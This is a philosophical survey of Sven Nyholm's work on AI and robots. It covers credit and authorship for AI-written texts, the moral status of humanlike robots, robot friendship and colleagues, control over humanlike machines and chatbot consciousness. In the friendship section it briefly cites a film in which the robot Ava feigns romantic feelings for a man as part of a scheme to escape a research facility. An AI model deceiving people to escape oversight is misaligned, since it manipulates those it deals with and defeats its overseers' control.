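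Nyholm (2025) argues in *The Future of Human Responsibility* that any account of responsibility gaps has to allow for asymmetries between praise and blame, both in what motivates people to seek one or avoid the other and in what makes them deserve either. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay wants credit for it, but will be tempted to blame the chatbot if the essay cites a book that does not exist. Not checking the references is enough to deserve blame, but deserving praise normally takes some skill or effort, and typing a one-line request takes very little. The student can therefore be fully to blame for the invented book and deserve almost no credit for the good paragraphs around it.

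For the same reason, responsibilization cannot fill a gap in credit. It is generous of a doctor to accept a burden without being at fault, but a student cheats by accepting praise for a chatbot's work.

### Texts without an author

Nyholm applies a similar idea to authorship. He told Miller that a person who leaves more of the work to AI has a weaker claim to be the author of the result. Someone can be fully the author of a text or only "kind of" its author. Nyholm thinks it makes little sense to regard an AI as an author, so the AI does not gain the share of authorship that the human loses. Some texts will therefore have no author, and he allows that this might be fine.

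Nyholm raises what he calls the "elusive author problem" for people who list a chatbot as co-author. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, he points out that successive messages in a chat may go to data centres in different places, and that a specialized version of the model may handle one question and a general version another. Yet the user seems to be talking to a single partner throughout. Anyone who wants to identify the co-author must either name the whole scattered system or admit that there is no distinct individual to name.

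Being scattered does not seem enough to disqualify an author, though. A committee can write a report with its members in ten cities, and readers readily treat the committee as the author. The committee differs from the chatbot because its members can answer for what they wrote, which is close to what Nyholm requires of a responsible agent. A chatbot is a harder case than an automated car, since it will respond to criticism by defending its paragraph or writing a better one. Nyholm would have to say that it does not *understand* the criticism, or that answering for a text involves more than producing replies, such as having something to lose if the text is wrong.

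### The article that Claude wrote

In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, knowing that the AI model Claude had written most of it. According to the introduction to Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein is the only named author, but the acknowledgements mention Claude, and he included an account of how they had worked together. Svensson reports that the journal's editor, Jason Brennan, said the publisher does not allow AI systems as authors or co-authors.

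Nyholm's view of authorship, though this application of it is not his own, suggests that Svensson is wrong to call the article entirely Claude's. Goldstein contributed enough that the text is not authorless, but not enough to be its author in the full sense. His share is large if authorship lies mainly in the ideas and small if it lies in composing the sentences. A single scale from "fully" to "kind of" does not capture this difference. Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student, who would normally be an author as well. On Nyholm's view nobody fills the student's place here, so part of the authorship is missing.

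Kyle van Oosterum asks instead what writers may use AI for. His principle, which Weinberg discusses in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (2026), is that, other things equal, one may have a language model do something if and only if one may ask a human to do it. A writer may have AI transcribe interviews, raise objections to a thesis or suggest cuts, because a human assistant could do the same, but may not have it produce an article without disclosing it. Weinberg restates the principle in terms of performing a task rather than asking for it. In his version, AI may perform a task in professional writing if and only if it would be permissible for a human to perform it.

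The principle has an awkward result in Goldstein's case. A philosopher who had a student write most of an article and thanked the student only in the acknowledgements would be doing something wrong. On Weinberg's version, it would follow that Goldstein did too. But the philosopher wrongs the student by withholding credit that the student has earned, and on Nyholm's view Claude has earned none. Both cases do risk misleading readers about who did the work. Goldstein reduced that risk by describing his method, though a reader who sees only the article's byline would not know how it was written. Linacre notes in *Philosophically speaking* (2026) that the journal hoped publication would prompt debate on such matters, including whether to require more prominent disclosure.

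Van Oosterum adds that the author remains responsible for the final text, just as an author cannot blame a human assistant for a published error. Nyholm could agree, in which case Goldstein would be fully responsible for any mistakes in the article but would deserve only part of the credit for its merits.

### Who needs to know who wrote it

Udo Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks it is enough that someone answers for a text. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) calls the worry about "authorless" essays a pseudo-problem. He argues that journals need a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. It doesn't matter for that purpose who wrote the sentences, and editors could not find out anyway, because detection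 software is unreliable, is easy to defeat with light editing and tends to misclassify the prose of non-native English speakers.

This deals with blame better than with credit. Schuklenk leaves credit to funders and to hiring and promotion committees, but they rely heavily on the names printed on articles. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* took the opposite position and decided later in August to prohibit such work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The journal notes in its new policy that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to do the first but few to do the second.

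Goldstein's defence appeals only to the spread of knowledge. Svensson quotes him as saying that his goal is to discover important new truths and that good use of AI increases their number. Even if he is right, this doesn't address the journal's concern about identifying talent. A less drastic response would be to require a statement of who did what, like the one in the paper by Lang and colleagues. Such a statement could credit Goldstein for the thesis without suggesting that he wrote every sentence.

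Either rule depends heavily on honesty. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, but warns that the figure varies with the detection software and the threshold for false positives. If Schuklenk is right about the software, a ban will mostly stop people who, like Goldstein, disclose what they did.

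## Humanlike robots and chatbot companions: how people should treat them

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics. Sophia has a woman's face and can smile, smirk and raise its eyebrows, but its conversation was much more limited at the time. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called this grant of citizenship insulting, because the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many people, particularly women and migrant workers. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk, and asked whether the technology channels would cover that too. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, treats jokes like Porter's as a serious challenge, since they suggest that no amount of humanlike performance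 can give a machine moral status.

Nyholm opens *Humans and Robots* with the robot Sophia. When motors move Sophia's face into a smile, we tend to suppose that the robot is pleased. We attribute mental states in this way with very little prompting. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, cite a 1944 study of how people see social meaning in the movements of geometric figures. They also describe owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO who held funerals for their pets after the company stopped supporting older models.

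In a line that Durt quotes, Nyholm claims that "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature" and that nobody should confuse it with the inner life of a human being or an animal. He does not claim that robots cannot have minds. A robot has internal states that help explain what it does, such as a driverless car's representation of a cyclist, but we can explain Sophia's smile by its software and motors without mentioning pleasure. Durt complains that Nyholm leaves the natures of robots and humans vague, and Nyholm's phrase does tell us more about what a robot's inner life is not than about what it is. The phrase is a reasonable description of Sophia, but it could not settle the moral status of every future robot, because if a robot ever felt pain, the pain would matter however robotic it was.

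### Four answers about moral status

The most familiar answer is that a being's moral status depends on its properties, usually whether it can feel or think. The philosopher Vincent Müller holds that we can no more wrong a robot than a pencil or a toaster. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza also base moral status on properties, but they think robots might one day have humanlike consciousness and emotions. If such a robot did not differ from a person in any relevant way, it would deserve the same consideration.

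Danaher thinks this approach asks for knowledge that nobody has. He calls his own view ethical behaviourism, and argues for it as follows:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot that same status.
2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

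The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Danaher accepts that a being's moral status may ultimately depend on consciousness, but we can only infer anyone else's consciousness from what they do. Suppose a philosophical "zombie" looked and acted exactly like a human being but had no experiences. We would have no way to find out, and since "ought" implies "can", Danaher says we should treat it like anyone else. Likewise, if a robot consistently behaves as if it is in pain, we should treat it as we treat other beings that can feel pain.

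Nyholm's co-author Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that the strongest version of this theory relies on inference to the best explanation. We think a dog is in pain because pain best explains its yelping. But then we cannot look at behaviour alone, since something other than pain may explain it better. If an engineer installs a loudspeaker that screams whenever anyone hits the robot, the robot will scream consistently, but we know the loudspeaker is the reason. Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour in his broad sense, but this seems to help Smids more than Danaher, because dogs have brains that resemble ours in many ways and the robot does not.

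David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh instead defend a relational view, on which we should look at how people relate to robots and whether they welcome them into the moral community. An advantage of this view is that we can decide how to behave toward robots without first defining or detecting consciousness. Chris Wareham defends a version based on the Ubuntu idea that we become persons through other persons. But communities are often wrong about whom to welcome. Bryson's complaint about Sophia is an example, since a migrant worker does not have less moral status than a robot just because a government treats the robot better.

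Bryson herself thinks we should build only robots that we can use as tools. This is compatible with the first answer, since she accepts that a conscious robot would deserve consideration. She argues that because people choose what to build, they can avoid a conflict between their obligations to robots and to each other by not making robots they would owe anything to.

### Kicking a robot in private

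Nyholm's own position draws on several views about how people should treat humanlike robots. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) grants that a robot with a humanlike mind might be a full moral person, but he doubts that there will ever be one. He finds it more useful to ask what a robot represents. In his view, a robot that looks and behaves like a human being symbolizes human beings, and violence against it can be wrong because it glorifies violence against people. We would owe this restraint to each other, not to the robot.

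Morales reads *Humans and Robots* differently, as saying that we should treat humanoid robots with respect because they exhibit agency. That would be hard to reconcile with the rest of Nyholm's work, because a driverless car has agency too and he never suggests that we owe it respect. The appeal to symbols explains why he would treat the two differently, since a car doesn't look like a person.

Suppose a man kicks his lifelike robot alone at home, and nobody ever finds out. Glorifying violence is difficult without an audience, so that part of Nyholm's reason no longer applies. But symbols can still matter in private. Someone who spits on a photograph of his sister when he is alone expresses contempt for her, even if she never hears of it. If the man kicks the robot because it looks like his former wife, he is doing something similar. But an engineer who kicks the same robot to test its balance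 expresses nothing about people, and neither, probably, does a man who kicks it as he would a stalled lawnmower.

So Nyholm's reason applies to some private kicks and not others, depending on what the person means by them. Even then, it shows only that the person has an ugly attitude. It would take evidence to show that people who kick robots will go on to kick people. Nyholm's reason is much weaker than the reason not to kick a dog, which applies equally in private and in public. That seems right if the robot feels nothing.

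Robert Sparrow adds that cruelty to a robot dog can reflect badly on a person's character, but kindness to one cannot reflect well on it. The second claim is not obvious. A child who puts a blanket over a robot dog is practising gentleness, and most parents would be pleased to see it.

### Friends and lovers

What a robot represents matters much less when someone wants it as a partner. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) examine the ideas that lovers are a good match, value each other as particular individuals, and are steadfastly committed to each other. From these three ideas they derive a "job description" for a robot that could take part in mutual love. They tentatively conclude that such a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve.

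A robot could be an excellent match on the surface, because its makers can give it whatever tastes and opinions the customer likes. It would be harder for the robot to value the customer as an individual, or to be committed to them. Commitment normally involves staying when one could leave, and a robot that cannot do anything else has not chosen to stay. Nyholm and Frank insist that what happens "on the inside" matters greatly. A woman who discovered that her husband had pretended to love her for twenty years to inherit her house would not think the marriage had been a good one just because he had always behaved well. Nyholm makes a related point about friendship in Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*, saying that people care about what others think, and that robots, having no emotions, cannot create that kind of intimacy.

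Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, replies that robots can plausibly be friends even in Aristotle's most demanding sense. In this "virtue friendship", unlike one based on usefulness or pleasure, two people wish each other well, admire each other and share the same values. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Danaher reasons that in ordinary friendships we know the other person's goodwill is genuine only through "certain consistent performances". If a robot performs in the same way, he argues, it would be arbitrary to deny that it is a friend.

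Danaher is right in one way, since the woman in the example could only have discovered the truth from something her husband did or wrote. But she is upset by what she learns about the previous twenty years, when his performance was flawless. In *The technological future of love*, Nyholm, Danaher and Earp discuss a film in which a robot, Ava, as part of a scheme to escape from a research facility, convinces a man that she has romantic feelings for him. Danaher could say that Ava's performance was not consistent for long enough, but that doesn't help the man while he is deciding whether to trust her.

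Affectionate behaviour is also weaker evidence of goodwill in a robot than in a friend. People do fake affection, but it takes effort and they usually have a particular motive. A company that sells companions has a motive to make every one of them seem affectionate, whether or not any of them feels anything.

Danaher can fall back on the more modest claim that robots can fill other friendship roles and improve people's friendships with each other. In *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) allows something similar. He argues that existing robots fail two conditions of friendship, mutual love and mutual recognition, but that some people have "quasi-friendships" with them, which only appear to be friendships. Whether quasi-friendships are good for people depends partly on what they replace. Nyholm and Frank have since worried that sex robots may keep some people from having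 relationships with other people, which they consider more valuable. That risk is smaller for a lonely person with no prospect of human company.

### Colleagues

Nyholm and Smids (2020) argue in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* that a robot's behaviour can meet many of the criteria for being a good colleague. They think this is easier than being a good friend or lover because we care less about our colleagues' inner lives. If a colleague is reliable, pleasant and helpful when there is a lot of work, most of us do not much mind what they privately think of us. People already become attached to machines at work. *Are friends electric?*, a review of research on human-robot relationships, mentions soldiers who became attached to the bomb-disposal robots they worked with.

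Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, disagree. They list what people get from good colleagues:

- solidarity and recognition, from colleagues who keep a professional distance
- emotional support and appreciation, from colleagues who are also friends
- shared experience and shared achievement, from working on something together

They argue that AI systems can provide at most some of these, since such systems lack robust autonomy, an inner life and equal moral and political status. For example, a colleague's praise is valuable as recognition because she has done the job herself and knows how hard it was. A robot in the same warehouse can say the same words, but it has never been tired and so doesn't know how hard the work is.

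Bieber and Unruh also point out that workplaces benefit people outside them. Colleagues from different backgrounds learn to compromise and get used to each other, which is useful practice for democratic life. A worker surrounded by agreeable robots would get little of this practice.

This does not refute Nyholm and Smids, who mostly compare colleagues with friends and lovers. A robot can still come closer to being a good colleague than to being a good husband. But someone who loses all their human colleagues loses more than reliable help, so the paper does not show that replacing them with robots is harmless. Its argument is compatible with Bieber and Unruh's proposal to give strict priority to relationships between human colleagues.

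### Control over something that looks like a person

When Elon Musk presented plans for the humanoid "Tesla Bot" in August 2021, he said it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. This would reassure most people who worry about AI, but Nyholm sees a possible problem with having complete control over a humanlike robot. Control over oneself is often good in itself, as part of virtue or autonomy, but complete control over another adult is bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If a robot represents a person, complete control over it may represent something bad.

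Losing control over a humanlike robot might be dangerous, but keeping control might be, or symbolise, domination of a person. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma. The Tesla Bot has no face and little individuality, so the symbolism is fairly weak. It is stronger for Erica, a robot that the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a human woman. Ishiguro has also built a robot copy of himself, and his control over it might count as an extended form of self-control. But few people would want him to build a copy of them and sell it to a stranger.

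One objection is that control over people is often acceptable. Parents control small children, as Nyholm accepts, and employers can tell employees what to do during working hours. Safety also doesn't seem to require control over everything a robot does, since it may be enough to set limits and be able to stop it. These points make the dilemma less severe, but employees can resign and children grow up, while a robot remains somebody's property. One participant in a 2025 study, *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, was unsure how much emotion to give a cleaning robot since, "in practice, you own it like a slave".

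The argument is much stronger against building humanlike robots than against controlling them. If a lifelike robot is about to injure someone, whoever is nearest should switch it off, whatever that symbolizes. Designers can usually avoid the symbolic problem by choosing another shape, which is the solution Nyholm prefers. He makes an exception where the human form has a strong justification, as it may for Kaspar, a robot that therapists use in experimental treatment of children with autism. He also suggests controlling humanlike robots in a way that signals our distaste for doing so, but it is hard to imagine how. Apologizing to a robot before switching it off, for example, would only make it seem more like a person.

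In the chapter *Social Robots* (2026), Nyholm argues that robots are more socially disruptive the more humanlike they are. Bringing them into social life requires us either to extend our norms for dealing with people to robots or to develop separate norms. He claims that Bryson and Gunkel, though they seem to disagree, both support the view that social robots are disruptive.

Extending the old norms has a practical problem. Nyholm et al. imagine a care robot that gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill as a result. We would expect a human carer to answer for this, but the company points to the small print, under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The robot has the role of a carer without the obligations, and nobody else has taken them on. Separate norms could at least require the company to take on those obligations. But people would find the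 new norms hard to follow if the robot's face and voice kept prompting them to apply the old ones.

### Chatbots that may or may not be conscious

In 2022 Nyholm expected that the best AI systems would be extensions of our own agency, most likely computer programs or robots with a non-human form. Chatbots have made that view look incomplete, because people confide in them and fall in love with them even though they have no faces. Users of a companion app such as Replika may feel that the company would be killing a friend if it deleted the app. The participant who mentioned slavery was talking about a cleaning robot's emotions, not its shape. If humanlike behaviour is enough to represent a person, Nyholm's worry about control applies to a text-only companion.

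People are not consistent in how they treat chatbots, like the student who confides in one and then has it write an essay. Miller asked Nyholm in November 2026 whether such switching was any different from what people do with each other. Nyholm compared it to being friends with your doctor in a small town. In an emergency the doctor has to treat you as "a piece of meat, so to speak", and a few weeks later you are playing tennis together again. He considers this natural. The comparison is imperfect, because the doctor ignores the friendship for the friend's sake, while the student switches for his own convenience and the chatbot does not seem to be someone who could mind.

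Nyholm is most doubtful about whether these machines are conscious. He told Miller that he finds it hard to believe we will have conscious AI anytime soon, partly because consciousness seems to require a body, or at least hardware, with sensors that take in an environment the system then experiences. An internal model of the world may also be necessary, but he doubts that it is enough. A driverless car therefore meets one of his conditions better than a chatbot does, though hardly anyone becomes romantically attached to one. Conversation strongly prompts people to attribute minds to machines, but on this view it is poor evidence of consciousness.

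He also explains what chatbots say about themselves. People talk a great deal about their experiences, so a model that reproduces patterns in its training data will often produce text that looks as if it came from a conscious being. Smids asked Danaher to consider this kind of explanation. A baby cries in pain before it has learned a word for pain, so its crying can't be an imitation of what others have said. With a chatbot, imitation is hard to rule out. This shows only that the chatbot's words are weak evidence of consciousness, since a conscious system could also have learned from us how to talk about being conscious.

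Nyholm expects the dispute to last. He thinks we will soon have systems that are "debatably conscious", Schwitzgebel's term for systems that count as conscious on some respectable theories but not on others. People already disagree in a similar way about whether AI is intelligent. In February 2026 Eddy Chen, David Danks and two computer scientists argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence, and critics such as Gary Marcus accused them of changing the definition. Agreement about intelligence would not settle whether the systems feel anything.

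Two chapters in the 2026 collection that Nyholm co-edited disagree about what to do in the meantime. Parisa Moosavi argues that we have little reason to give moral status to an AI that cannot feel, however capable it is. In her view, a machine has the goal of making paperclips only because people gave it that goal, just as they gave a toaster its purpose. John-Stewart Gordon replies that this approach could lead us to overlook beings with moral value, and he makes the same objection to the relational view.

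Gordon's worry also applies to Nyholm's reason for restraint. A rule based on what machines symbolise would protect a lifelike robot that feels nothing, but not a conscious system that doesn't look human. Nyholm would agree that such a system mattered for its own sake if he believed it was conscious. But he has no comparable rule for systems whose consciousness is debatable, and his advice to avoid the human form would not help a company decide whether it could delete one.
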